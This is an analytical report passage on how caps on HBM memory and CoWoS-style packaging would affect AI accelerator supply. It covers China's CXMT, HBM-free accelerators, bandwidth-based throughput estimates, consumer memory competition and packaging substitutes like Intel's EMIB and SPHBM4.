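CXMT used only about 2% of its wafer capacity for HBM at the end of 2025, a year after the rule. Wang and colleagues expect it to use about 30,000 of its 350,000 monthly wafers, or 9%, for HBM by the end of 2026. CXMT earns much higher margins on ordinary DRAM, and the prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect the Chinese government to push the company to make more HBM, which would raise its share of the world's HBM wafers from 1% in 2025 to 12% by 2028.

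The rule probably sped up China's progress on HBM, but it is impossible to say by how much. CXMT would have had good reasons to enter such a fast-growing market anyway, and China wanted its own supply of AI chips long before December 2024.

Some of the problems came from how the United States applied the rule. The bureau left CXMT off its Entity List. A listing would have made it hard for the company to buy American tools. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to Japan's lobbying for the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, which relies heavily on Chinese customers. CXMT could therefore stockpile tools as Huawei stockpiled memory, and it probably has enough to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027.

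### Effects on ordinary computing in China

China's ordinary memory industry prospered under the rule. Its 12 listed memory companies earned 117.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, after a small loss a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026). CXMT earned 77.6 billion yuan of this, with a gross margin of 85%. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to add more wafer capacity in 2026 than Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron.

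The profits count against the fear that restricting HBM and its stacking tools would cripple ordinary DRAM production, but they don't prove that the rule was harmless, because they came from the worldwide shortage. Chinese phone and PC makers paid more for memory, as did their competitors everywhere. CXMT offered them little relief, since its average price in early 2026 was only 5 to 10% below those of the three leading makers.

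The rule could harm these buyers more in future, as CXMT moves wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. The Korean outlet Digital Today considers a case in which CXMT moves 20% of its capacity, which Wang and colleagues forecast it will do by the end of 2028. With a yield of 25%, compared with SK Hynix's 70%, CXMT needs almost three times as many wafers to make the same amount of HBM. The world's supply of ordinary memory therefore falls more when Huawei gets a stack from CXMT than when it gets one from Korea.

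The HBM shortage may have helped Chinese phone makers in another way. SMIC makes both phone processors and accelerators for Huawei on its advanced production lines. It has less reason to move wafers from phone processors to accelerators if there is no HBM for the accelerators.

China also retaliated against US chip controls by restricting exports of critical minerals, which many industries outside AI need. It was responding to the controls as a whole, not just the HBM rule. Such retaliation is a drawback of denying technology to a rival, and an agreed cap might avoid it.

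### What would carry over to a worldwide cap

Companies would also try to stockpile HBM before a cap, and negotiations between governments would probably give them more than nine months' notice. Stockpiling would be harder for them than it was for Huawei, because Samsung had HBM to spare in 2024, while AI companies now use almost all of the supply. A company that wanted a large reserve would have to build fewer accelerators or outbid its rivals. Governments could also count existing stacks against each company's quota, which the United States could not do with stacks already in China.

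Accelerator designers would also use less memory per chip, as Huawei has. The 910C uses eight stacks, while the 950DT gets more bandwidth from four newer ones. Before packaging losses, two million stacks would be enough for 250,000 910Cs or 500,000 950DTs. Nvidia is already considering similar savings because memory is scarce and expensive. Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, first planned with a terabyte of memory, could have as little as 192 gigabytes. Halving the supply of HBM would therefore reduce the number of accelerators by less than half, although many of them would be worse at running large models.

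China has been short of HBM partly because its own manufacturer, CXMT, is still learning to make it, a limit that needs no enforcement. But SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron already make HBM well, so under a cap only inspections and penalties would keep their output down. A government that left the agreement could increase production much faster than China has.

A cap would also need China's consent. If CXMT stayed outside the cap, it could sell HBM to every buyer the cap left short, a much larger market than the US rule gave it. China had almost no HBM production to give up in 2024, but by 2028 it may have a substantial industry, built partly because the United States cut off its HBM imports.

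## AI accelerators built without HBM

Half of the accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 have no HBM. Huawei had little choice, but companies outside China have also designed accelerators without HBM because it is expensive and hard to get. Some use the graphics memory (GDDR) found in gaming cards, some use phone memory (LPDDR), and others keep the whole model in the processor's own memory. The performance of these chips suggests how much AI work would continue under a cap on HBM, and the types of memory they use show who else would lose memory.

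### Graphics memory

Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX in September 2025 as a chip for prefill, with 128 gigabytes of what Nvidia called "cost-efficient" GDDR7. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) explain in *Another Giant Leap* that Nvidia left out HBM because an accelerator reading a long prompt leaves most of its HBM bandwidth idle, and because HBM had become the most expensive component in Nvidia's GB300 package. The CPX was to have 60% of the arithmetic speed of the standard Rubin GPU and a tenth of its memory bandwidth. Its memory would sit on the circuit board, so it would not need CoWoS packaging. SemiAnalysis put its manufacturing cost at about a quarter of Rubin's, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Rubin CPX could force AMD back to the drawing board*.

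Nvidia appears to have abandoned this version before making it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that the CPX was missing from the company's roadmap in March 2026. PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light* relayed a Korean report that found no sign of orders for the chip's memory or circuit boards. Later in the year, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said Nvidia had revived the project and planned to start production in early 2027. According to Li Jia's report for Wallstreetcn, the new CPX has 168 gigabytes of HBM4 instead of GDDR7.

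Memory prices may explain the change. Patel and colleagues put GDDR7 at less than half the cost of HBM per gigabyte in 2025. If HBM cost $12 per gigabyte and GDDR7 $6, a three-fold rise in the price of GDDR7 would have made it more expensive than HBM. Conventional memory prices as a whole rose about six-fold by the end of 2026, while HBM contract prices fell. The failure of the first CPX is therefore weak evidence of what would happen under a cap. If Nvidia couldn't buy more HBM at any price, the original design would become attractive again.

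Some AI companies already use gaming chips. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 workstation card, like its RTX 5090 gaming card, has a large single die connected to GDDR7 memory. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia ordered parts for huge numbers of RTX Pro cards, which it originally planned to sell in China in place of the H20.

### Phone memory

Intel's Crescent Island is a 350-watt, air-cooled card with LPDDR5X. Intel's own version has 160 gigabytes of memory, and its partners can fit up to 480. Intel planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026 and launch the card in 2027, according to TweakTown's *Intel 'Crescent Island' GPUs set to have up to 480 GB LPDDR5X* (2026). Like the CPX, it is mainly for prefill, as HotHardware's *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores, 480GB LPDDR5X* explains.

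Intel has not announced the card's bandwidth, but the circuit board's layout allows a rough estimate. Tom's Hardware's *PCB shots appear of Intel's Crescent Island, revealing a single GPU setup* reports places for 20 memory packages. If each package has 32 data wires running at 9.6 gigabits per second, the total bandwidth would be 768 gigabytes per second, about 4% of Rubin's.

Qualcomm's AI200 card shows that a designer can get much more bandwidth from phone memory by using a lot of it. Each card has 768 gigabytes, and Qualcomm's *AI200* gives a total bandwidth of 414 terabytes per second for a rack of 56 cards. That is 7.4 terabytes per second per card, almost as much as the 8 terabytes per second of Nvidia's GB300. To reach 7.4 terabytes per second, a card would need about 96 phone memory packages with 64 wires each.

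According to the cloud company Spheron's *Qualcomm AI200 vs NVIDIA GPUs*, the AI200 had not shipped by mid-2026, and Qualcomm had not published its arithmetic speed. Qualcomm (2025) announced that the Saudi company Humain plans to install 200 megawatts of AI200s and their successor, the AI250, starting in 2026. Humain has already received 1,024 systems based on Qualcomm's AI100, a 2019 design. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm's 2019-vintage AI100 chip finally scores a major deployment* suggests that Humain may simply have bought what was available while newer chips were on back order.

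Qualcomm advertises that the AI250, due in 2027, will have 18 times the "effective" bandwidth of the AI200. That would make phone memory a serious rival to HBM if customers get it in practice, but nobody outside the company has tested it yet.

### Memory on the processor

SRAM is memory built from the same transistors as the processor, on the same die. It is extremely fast but takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM. Nvidia says each of its Groq 3 chips has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. That is almost eight times the bandwidth of a Rubin, but less than a five-hundredth of the capacity. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, would need a thousand Groq 3 chips or two Rubins to hold it.

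Nvidia puts 256 of these chips in a rack called the LPX, which went into full production in August 2026 with Nebius as its first cloud customer. Nvidia sells the rack as a companion to its Rubin accelerators, which use HBM. According to Nvidia, the Rubins read the prompts, and the two kinds of chip jointly compute every layer of the model during decode. LPX racks used this way would help a company get faster answers from its HBM accelerators, but the company would still need those accelerators.

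Cerebras makes each processor out of a whole silicon wafer. Its CS-4 system, with three wafers, began shipping in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Systems*. According to Cerebras (2026), OpenAI agreed in January to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems in stages. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* describes one use, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding assistant that produces over 1,000 tokens a second, 13 times as fast as GPT-5.5. This is the best evidence that a leading AI company can serve customers without HBM, although so far OpenAI has used Cerebras for a fast, specialised product.

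| Product | Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 288 | 19.2 | 2,300 |
| Rubin CPX, 2025 design | GDDR7 | 128 | 2 | 880 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | GDDR7 | 32 | 1.8 | 575 |
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR5X | 160 | about 0.8 | 350 |
| Qualcomm AI200 card | LPDDR5X | 768 | 7.4 | 2,500 |
| Groq 3 LPX rack | SRAM | 128 | 38,400 | – |
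| Cerebras CS-4 | SRAM | about 130 | 129,600 | – |

*Rubin's memory figures are from Nvidia and its power from Kuo. The CPX's power is an estimate by Patel and colleagues and includes its memory. The AI200's is its share of the rack's power. The CS-4's capacity assumes 44 gigabytes per wafer, as in the original version of the processor.*

### How fast each chip could run one model

Anyone can download and run Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. It uses all of its 31 billion parameters for every token, and at 16-bit precision they take up about 62 gigabytes, according to *Benchmarking Gemma 4 on DGX Spark*. For a single user, the upper limit in tokens per second is the memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token, so a Rubin, at 19,200 gigabytes per second, could produce at most 19,200 ÷ 62, or about 310. The 2025 version of the CPX could produce at most 32.

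With short conversations, a batch of ten users would get almost ten times as many tokens in total as one user on any of these chips, and Rubin's lead would stay about the same. Long conversations change the comparison, because each user's KV cache takes up memory capacity and bandwidth.

oMLX's *gemma-4-31B-it*, a test on an Apple M3 Ultra, gives an idea of how large these caches are. As the conversation grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, memory use rose by about 13 gigabytes and speed fell from 16.9 to 10.6 tokens a second. The table assumes that every user has a 64,000-token conversation and that each chip serves as many of these conversations as fit in its memory.

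| Hardware | Limit for one user (tokens/s) | Long conversations that fit | Limit for each | Limit for all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 310 | 17 | 68 | 1,150 |
| Qualcomm AI200 card | 119 | 54 | 10 | 520 |
| Rubin CPX, 2025 design | 32 | 5 | 16 | 79 |
| Intel Crescent Island | 12 | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| Two RTX 5090s | 58 | 0 | – | – |

*Calculated for Gemma 4 31B at 16 bits, ignoring the first 1,000 tokens of cache. One RTX 5090 is too small to hold the model.*

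The AI200 does well on total throughput because it has room for so many users at once, but each would get about ten tokens a second, which is tiresome for a person and very slow for a coding agent. It could give each user a faster response by serving fewer of them.

This kind of calculation is not useful for SRAM machines. If all 256 chips in an LPX rack read their share of Gemma at once, the limit would be about 620,000 tokens a second. Nvidia says the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second with a context of 100,000 tokens. At these speeds, other delays, such as moving data between chips, evidently matter far more than memory bandwidth. Nvidia says the measured speed is still four times that of the nearest competing platform.

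On conventional memory, measured speeds follow the formula closely. oMLX's *gemma-4-31b-it* records 7.3 tokens a second for the 59-gigabyte model on an Apple laptop chip, the M5 Max. In two other oMLX tests, versions compressed to 32 and 18 gigabytes reached 14.7 and 27.0 tokens a second, respectively. Multiplying speed by size gives between 430 and 475 gigabytes per second each time. Users ran these tests, but all three results are unlikely to agree so closely by chance.

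Batching helped less than it should in theory. Eight users on the M3 Ultra got a combined 46 tokens a second, only 2.7 times what one user got alone. Gaming cards also fall short of their theoretical limits. *Gemma 4 26B-A4B NVFP4 vs Qwen 3.6 27B Q4_K_M*, from the review site SpecPicks, reports about 52 tokens a second for an RTX 5090 running a compressed 27-billion-parameter model, compared with a maximum of 128 under the formula.

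### What can move to slower memory

Prefill, the stage in which a model processes its prompt, is easy to move to chips without HBM. On the M5 Max, Gemma processed a 4,096-token prompt in six seconds, but it would take more than nine minutes to generate an answer of the same length.

An accelerator with slow memory needs longer prompts to keep its arithmetic units busy. With 4-bit weights, each byte holds two parameters, so it supports four operations per prompt token. The CPX could do 10,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, so it would need a prompt of about 2,500 tokens. Rubin needs about 400. Prompts for coding agents and document searches are often much longer than 2,500 tokens.

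Prefill also works over slow links between chips. Patel and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that takes up 335 gigabytes at 4 bits. It is too big for one CPX, but several can each hold a few layers and pass intermediate results to the next chip, at about 7 kilobytes per token. At that size, the CPX's ordinary PCIe connection could carry 18 million tokens a second, while its processor could handle fewer than 270,000. An operator can therefore save on fast networking as well as on HBM.

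Small models are easy to move to chips without HBM because the chip has less data to read for each token. Two Nvidia L4 cards, which use graphics memory and together rent for $2.80 an hour, can run a compressed Gemma for one user at 23.4 tokens a second, a comfortable reading speed, according to *Gemma 4 31B Serves at 23 Tokens/Sec on $2.80/Hr GCP L4s*. But at that speed, the rental costs about $33 per million tokens, so a company with many customers would need to batch their requests or find faster memory.

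Decode for large numbers of users is much harder to move off HBM, as the table shows. Huawei's product names reflect the difference. The "PR" in 950PR, which has no HBM, stands for prefill and recommendation, while the "DT" in the HBM version stands for decode and training.

Slower memory may be good enough for training, which depends mostly on arithmetic, but training also has to store more data. Patel and colleagues explain that an accelerator in training writes its intermediate results to HBM, along with the gradients (the corrections to each weight) and running statistics about them. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, eight times as much as running the model at 16 bits. For Gemma that is roughly 500 gigabytes, before counting the intermediate results. GDDR accelerators would have to divide this among many chips, and the CPX's external link had about a fourteenth of the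 bandwidth of Rubin's. Reinforcement learning also adds a lot of decode. A developer could probably train a frontier model this way, but would need more chips, different software and a better network than Nvidia planned for the CPX.

### The penalty for doing without HBM

Going without HBM may carry no penalty for prefill. Matching one Rubin's arithmetic speed would take 1.7 of the original CPXs. At a quarter of the Rubin's cost each, they would cost about 40% as much in total and use about 1,500 watts, compared with 2,300 for the Rubin. This comparison assumes 2025 memory prices and peak speeds, and Patel and colleagues doubt that the CPX could have stayed near its peak on so little power.

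The penalty for decode is large. Matching one Rubin's memory bandwidth would take about ten CPXs, which would cost 2.4 times as much and use 3.7 times the power. With the long conversations in the table, it would take 15 CPXs, at 3.6 times the cost and more than five times the power. The AI200 does better, as between two and three cards would match a Rubin. Nvidia expects a 100-megawatt data centre to hold 40,000 Rubins, which is 2,500 watts each including the rest of the system. An AI200's share of its rack's power is the same, so matching a Rubin with AI200s would take between two and three times the power. Qualcomm has not published a price for the AI200.

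These differences mean that a moderate cap on HBM could have little effect on AI services. Kuo estimates that more than half of the work of running models is processing input. If it is exactly half, a company that wanted a million Rubins but could get only 500,000 could reach the same capacity by using all of them for decode and buying about 830,000 CPXs for prefill. It would need slightly fewer large processor dies, since a Rubin has two and a CPX has one.

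The switch would take time, since the CPX was more than a year from delivery when Nvidia announced it. The fixed ratio of chips would also suit some customers badly. Within a few years, though, halving HBM supply would reduce AI services by less than half. Cuts beyond half would have a much greater effect, because a company would need ten or more GDDR chips to replace each further Rubin it lost.

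### Competition for consumer memory

Whether AI's move to conventional memory would hurt other buyers depends on which work moves. HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as conventional memory, so the 288 gigabytes in a Rubin take up about as much as 864 gigabytes of conventional memory would. The CPXs that could replace a Rubin for prefill carry 213 gigabytes of GDDR7. According to *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), GDDR7 holds about 70% as much data as LPDDR5X, a phone memory, in the same area, so the CPXs use the capacity of about 300 gigabytes of LPDDR5X. The switch would leave memory makers enough capacity to produce more than 500 gigabytes of conventional memory for other customers.

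Replacing the same Rubin for decode would take roughly twice as much memory capacity as the cap freed. Ten CPXs carry about 1,300 gigabytes of GDDR7, equivalent to more than 1,800 gigabytes of phone memory. The two or three AI200 cards that could do the job carry about 2,000 gigabytes. Buyers of slow memory need many chips to get enough wires, even if they don't need the capacity. A strict cap on HBM could therefore leave phone and laptop makers worse off than no cap, if AI companies were willing to pay for the replacements.

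The supply of gaming cards could suffer even in the prefill case, because they need GDDR7 in particular. The 830,000 CPXs in the example would use as much of it as 6.6 million gaming cards with 16 gigabytes each. Factories can't switch to making GDDR7 quickly. Patel and colleagues report that when Nvidia urgently wanted it for its RTX Pro cards, only Samsung could supply it, partly because SK Hynix and Micron had committed their wafers to HBM. Gaming cards were already scarce in 2026. TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumors* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia was cutting production of its current gaming cards and delaying the next generation because of the memory shortage. PC Gamer wrote that the loss of the CPX could be good news for its readers.

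Two hundred megawatts of AI200 racks would contain about 61 million gigabytes of LPDDR5X, enough for five million phones with 12 gigabytes each. That is a small share of the phone market, but it is only one customer's order. Systems built around HBM accelerators also use phone memory already. A rack of 72 Rubins has up to 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X for its ordinary processors, or 750 gigabytes per GPU. Wccftech reports that Nvidia's Rubin systems will use more of this memory in 2027 than Apple and Samsung combined. That is plausible, because if the two companies sold 480 million phones with an average of 8 gigabytes, it would take only about five million Rubins, in racks with the full 54 terabytes, to use more.

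SRAM machines spare the memory market but need more logic. Each wafer in a CS-4 is made on TSMC's 5 nanometre process and could have held about 600 phone processors. If each wafer drew 25 kilowatts, OpenAI's 750 megawatts would require 30,000 wafers over several years, a little over 1% of one year's supply. That would hardly affect phone makers, but the effect would be noticeable if AI companies tried to hold their largest models in SRAM for all their customers.

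Regulators would have trouble writing a rule to stop AI from moving to conventional memory. The CPX's bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second is barely above the 1.8 of the RTX 5090, a gaming card, so no sensible bandwidth limit could separate them. A capacity limit could, but it would also restrict laptops with 128 gigabytes of memory. Restricting only products with both high capacity and high bandwidth would exempt the laptops and the gaming card, but not the RTX Pro 6000, which engineers and film studios use. It would also exempt Crescent Island, an AI accelerator whose memory is much like that of an Apple desktop with an M3 Ultra.

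Arithmetic speed is a better dividing line. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia's gaming chips have only about a fifth of the arithmetic speed of the B200, an HBM accelerator of the same generation, while the CPX would have had 60% of Rubin's. But a regulator who can limit every chip's arithmetic speed has much less need to limit HBM.

Monitoring buyers might work better than classifying chips. An order for 43 terabytes of phone memory per rack looks different from a phone maker's order. But the cloud companies that would place it also buy enormous amounts of conventional memory for ordinary servers, so officials would have to check which machines the memory went into.

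## Packaging that can replace CoWoS

Some accelerators without HBM still need dense wiring between their dies, so a limit on packaging could restrain chips that a limit on memory would miss. In 2025 nearly all leading accelerators were packaged on TSMC's CoWoS lines. DIGITIMES expected only about 8% of high-end accelerator models to use similar lines at other companies. But other companies can do this kind of packaging, and several are expanding.

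TSMC itself uses the name CoWoS for three designs. CoWoS-S puts the processor and memory on one sheet of silicon, called a silicon interposer. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with thin layers of plastic and copper, and CoWoS-L adds small silicon bridges to such layers where dies meet. DIGITIMES expected CoWoS-L to reach a 75% share by the end of 2026, so a rule that defined CoWoS by its silicon interposer could fail to cover most of TSMC's CoWoS output.

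### Intel's bridges

Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) uses small pieces of silicon instead of an interposer. They sit in the substrate under the edges of neighbouring dies, so only the connections that need dense wiring have it.

EMIB's small bridges waste less silicon than large interposers. A round 300-millimetre wafer has room for seven interposers 80 millimetres square, which cover 63% of its area. The bridges fit together much more closely, and Intel claims to use almost 90% of the wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (2026). In the same article, the research firm Bernstein estimates that packaging a processor like Nvidia's Rubin costs $900 to $1,000 with CoWoS but would cost only a few hundred dollars with EMIB. Bernstein cautions that Intel has no production record with outside customers.

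The newest version of EMIB, EMIB-T, also runs power through the bridge, which the latest HBM needs. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Intel's Granite Rapids server processor, the solder bumps that connect a die to whatever lies beneath it are 45 microns apart. Intel has validated EMIB-T at about 36 microns, which fits around 65% more bumps into the same area, and is testing 25 microns.

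Intel packaged very few AI chips for other companies in 2026. In June, it was not producing packages in volume for any named outside AI customer. By December, it had validated HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron and started making the first batches of a large EMIB-T package for an unnamed customer, according to GeekRadar's *Intel's 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). Intel plans to increase production in 2027.

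Google will probably be the first large user. *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) describes Google's use of EMIB for a TPU as confirmed, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that Google has ordered more than 3 million TPUs for 2028. TrendForce notes that this would be about half of Google's output that year under Morgan Stanley's forecast. According to Tom's Hardware, the Taiwanese financial group Fubon expects Google to need 12 to 15 million TPUs of that generation, which would make Intel's share 20 to 25%. If a CoWoS wafer holds 7 to 15 such chips, the order would replace 200,000 to 430,000 wafers.

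Microsoft also announced in November 2026 that it would use EMIB for its own Azure chips, but gave no volume. Its first two Maia accelerators used CoWoS-S, according to 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026).

### Contractors, panels and whole wafers

Packaging contractors such as ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor have already expanded their capacity for AI chips. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays an estimate that these companies would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month to TSMC's 120,000 to 140,000 in 2026, or about 30% of the total. DIGITIMES had forecast 28% a year earlier. It also reported that Nvidia had placed orders with Amkor, and Huawei with China's SJ Semiconductor.

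Much of this work is overflow from TSMC. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) describes Nvidia and the cloud companies turning to Amkor and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC because TSMC is full. A cap on TSMC alone would also push orders to other packaging companies.

Contractors can also use fan-out packaging, which joins dies with copper wiring in layers of plastic, much as CoWoS-R does. Ahmad and colleagues describe a design by the chip company Marvell with lines 2 microns wide and 2 microns apart, which gives 250 wires per millimetre in each layer. Silicon can carry much finer wiring, so Marvell compensates with a custom memory base die that sends data over 1,024 wires at 32 gigabits per second each, matching the total rate of 2,048 wires at 16.

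TSMC is developing its own replacement, Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate (CoPoS), which uses rectangular panels to avoid the waste at the edges of a round wafer. TrendForce reports that pilot production should start in mid-2027 and full production in 2028 or 2029, with Nvidia's Feynman as the first product. A cap that named only "CoWoS" would then miss Nvidia's main accelerator, even though TSMC would still package it.

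Cerebras avoids this kind of packaging by leaving the wafer whole and connecting its parts with the wafer's own wiring. But its volumes are small. OpenAI's order would take only about 30,000 wafers over several years.

| Method | What connects the dies | Density | AI use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | Silicon, plastic layers, or both | Lines under 1 micron on silicon | 120,000–140,000 wafers a month |
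| Contractors' similar lines | Much the same | Varies | 50,000–60,000 wafers a month of new capacity |
| Fan-out | Copper in plastic layers | 2-micron lines in Marvell's design | Partly counted in the two rows above |
| EMIB-T | Silicon bridges in the substrate | Bumps about 36 microns apart | First batches |
| CoPoS | Interposers made on panels | Not published | None before 2027 |
| Wafer-scale | The wafer's own wiring | As fine as on a chip | Cerebras only |
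| SPHBM4 | An ordinary substrate | Bumps over 90 microns apart | Published standard |

### HBM on an ordinary substrate

Standard Package High Bandwidth Memory (SPHBM4) could weaken a packaging limit more than any other method. It would let a plant mount HBM on the kind of substrate used for ordinary PC and server processors. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, has published the specification.

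An SPHBM4 stack contains the same DRAM dies as HBM4 but has a different base die. This die combines every four of HBM4's 2,048 signals into one that runs four times as fast:

*2,048 wires × 8 gigabits = 512 wires × 32 gigabits = 16,384 gigabits per second*

Either way, the stack delivers about 2 terabytes per second. With a quarter as many signals, the bumps can be twice as far apart in the same area. Not counting the bumps for power, 2,048 signal bumps spaced 45 microns apart take up about 4.1 square millimetres, and so do 512 spaced 90 microns apart. An ordinary substrate can handle the wider spacing.

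The memory can also sit up to 20 millimetres from the processor instead of right against its edge. According to Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*, this lets three stacks share a 25-millimetre edge that had room for two. The author works for Eliyan, which sells technology for connecting dies and would benefit if the idea were widely adopted.

The difficulty moves from the package to the base die, which needs extra circuits to clean up such fast signals and correct errors. These circuits add a few nanoseconds of delay. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* predicts that SPHBM4 will be a niche product at first and that HBM4 and its successors will remain faster. The standard allows 22.4 to 46 gigabits per second per wire, or 1.4 to 2.9 terabytes per second per stack, but early versions will probably not reach the top of that range.

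If SPHBM4 works well, a company with enough memory could build a single-die accelerator without CoWoS or similar packaging. Larger accelerators would still need dense wiring between their processor dies, but less of it. For example, if an interposer holds two processors of 800 square millimetres each and eight memory stacks of 110 square millimetres each, moving the stacks onto the substrate would shrink the interposer by about a third. The same number of CoWoS wafers could then serve about 50% more accelerators.

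A limit on HBM would still work after this change, because the stacks would still come from the same few memory makers. However, a rule that defined HBM by its thousand-wire connection would miss SPHBM4. The US density rule would easily catch it, because even at the lowest speed a stack would need an area of more than 700 square millimetres to fall below the threshold.

At least one company in China can evidently attach HBM to a processor, given SJ Semiconductor's orders and the roughly 800,000 Ascend chips that Huawei made in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with Tom's Hardware, which suggests that Chinese designers could benefit most from SPHBM4 because Chinese packaging companies have nothing like CoWoS. China's more serious problem is that SPHBM4 needs HBM4 dies, and CXMT is still struggling with the previous generation.

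### How quickly capacity can grow

In 2023 TSMC planned to more than double its CoWoS capacity by the end of 2024 (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*). It has kept up roughly that pace since.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

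*Trade estimates and forecasts. The 2026 range is from TrendForce and the 2028 figure from AsiaAI.FYI. The 2027 figure is for output during the year, from Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.*

According to TrendForce, TSMC forecasts that its CoWoS capacity will grow by an average of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would multiply it about nineteen-fold. At this rate, halving capacity at the end of 2026 would take TSMC back to about where it was a year earlier. A cap's main effect would be to stop later growth.

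A packaging line takes much less time to build than a leading-edge chip factory. Chen puts the wait for equipment at seven to nine months or more. TSMC can also reuse buildings. In 2024 it bought a Tainan factory from the LCD maker Innolux and planned to start small-scale packaging there by the end of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024). Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* forecast that the site would pass 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, matching TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity two years earlier.

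By comparison, TSMC announced its second Arizona chip factory in December 2022 and has finished the building, but TrendForce reports that 3-nanometre production will begin in the second half of 2027. TSMC has built more slowly in Arizona than it usually does, so the usual difference is probably smaller.

The tools are less specialised too. TechSpot names two likely suppliers to TSMC's CoWoS lines, GPTC and Scientech, which make machines for cleaning and etching wafers in chemical baths. Chip factories use similar machines for many other purposes. The wiring in an interposer is far too coarse to need EUV lithography, so no supplier controls packaging the way ASML controls leading-edge chipmaking. Etching machines for deep vias are more specialised, and the US already restricts sales of the best ones to China. A government could delay a new packaging line by withholding tools, but it would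 struggle to prevent one for long.

### Will yield keep the substitutes small?

Other companies have offered alternatives to CoWoS for years without taking much of its business. Shilov (2026), in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*, calls CoWoS the de facto standard and says designers have usually turned to alternatives only when they could not get enough CoWoS, though this is starting to change. According to SemiWiki, it is widely understood in the industry that Intel's packaging business has one meaningful outside customer and one major product for the next two to three years.

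Yield is the main reason for caution. When a package fails, the manufacturer can lose the processors and memory inside it. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reports a yield of about 90% in Intel's technical validation of EMIB-T, compared with over 98% for ordinary processor packages. Kuo argues in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* that going from 90% to 98% is harder than reaching 90%. TSMC's CoWoS yields are already above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026).

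Suppose each package contains $6,000 of processors and memory. At a 98% yield, the components for one working accelerator cost $6,122. At 90%, they cost $6,667, or $545 more. That would use up most of the $600 or so that EMIB is supposed to save.

High yields are harder to reach with large substrates, which bend as they heat and cool. Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in a 240-millimetre test package at Intel's conference booth. Intel's managers are more confident about the 120-millimetre package. *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (권, 2026) quotes one manager as saying that substrate yield is already ahead of the year-end target, but Intel has not published the figure.

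Switching is slow even when the yield is good. A designer has to plan the processor dies for either EMIB or CoWoS-L because the two are incompatible, and then test the finished package with each supplier's memory. A company that lost its CoWoS supply next month could not move its current product to Intel.

These are good reasons to expect substitutes to stay small while customers can get CoWoS, but they are much weaker under a cap. An accelerator sells for many times the cost of its package, so a company with no other way to make one would accept a 90% yield. Even now, price matters less than availability. TSMC has considered raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. That increase would add at most $200 to a Rubin. Google spent months testing Intel's process because of the shortage alone, and every other designer would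 have the same reason to do so under a permanent cap.

A cap on CoWoS would therefore have been strong in 2025 and would still be fairly strong in 2026, when the alternatives are mostly contractors that work closely with TSMC. By 2028 Intel should be packaging millions of accelerators a year, and SPHBM4 may be available. Regulators could keep the cap useful for longer by including Intel, the main contractors and SJ Semiconductor from the start. The list of companies would still be short, but the cap would cover China only if China agreed.

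### What a wider rule would catch

A government could instead restrict every method of joining dies with dense wiring. This would stop designers from switching methods, but it would also cover many ordinary processors. 권 reports that Intel has shipped more than 150 million units with its EMIB and Foveros packaging. Foveros, which stacks dies on top of a base, is common in Intel's laptop chips. Clearwater Forest, a server processor, joins 17 dies with 12 EMIB bridges. Apple's M3 Ultra joins two large dies into one desktop processor.

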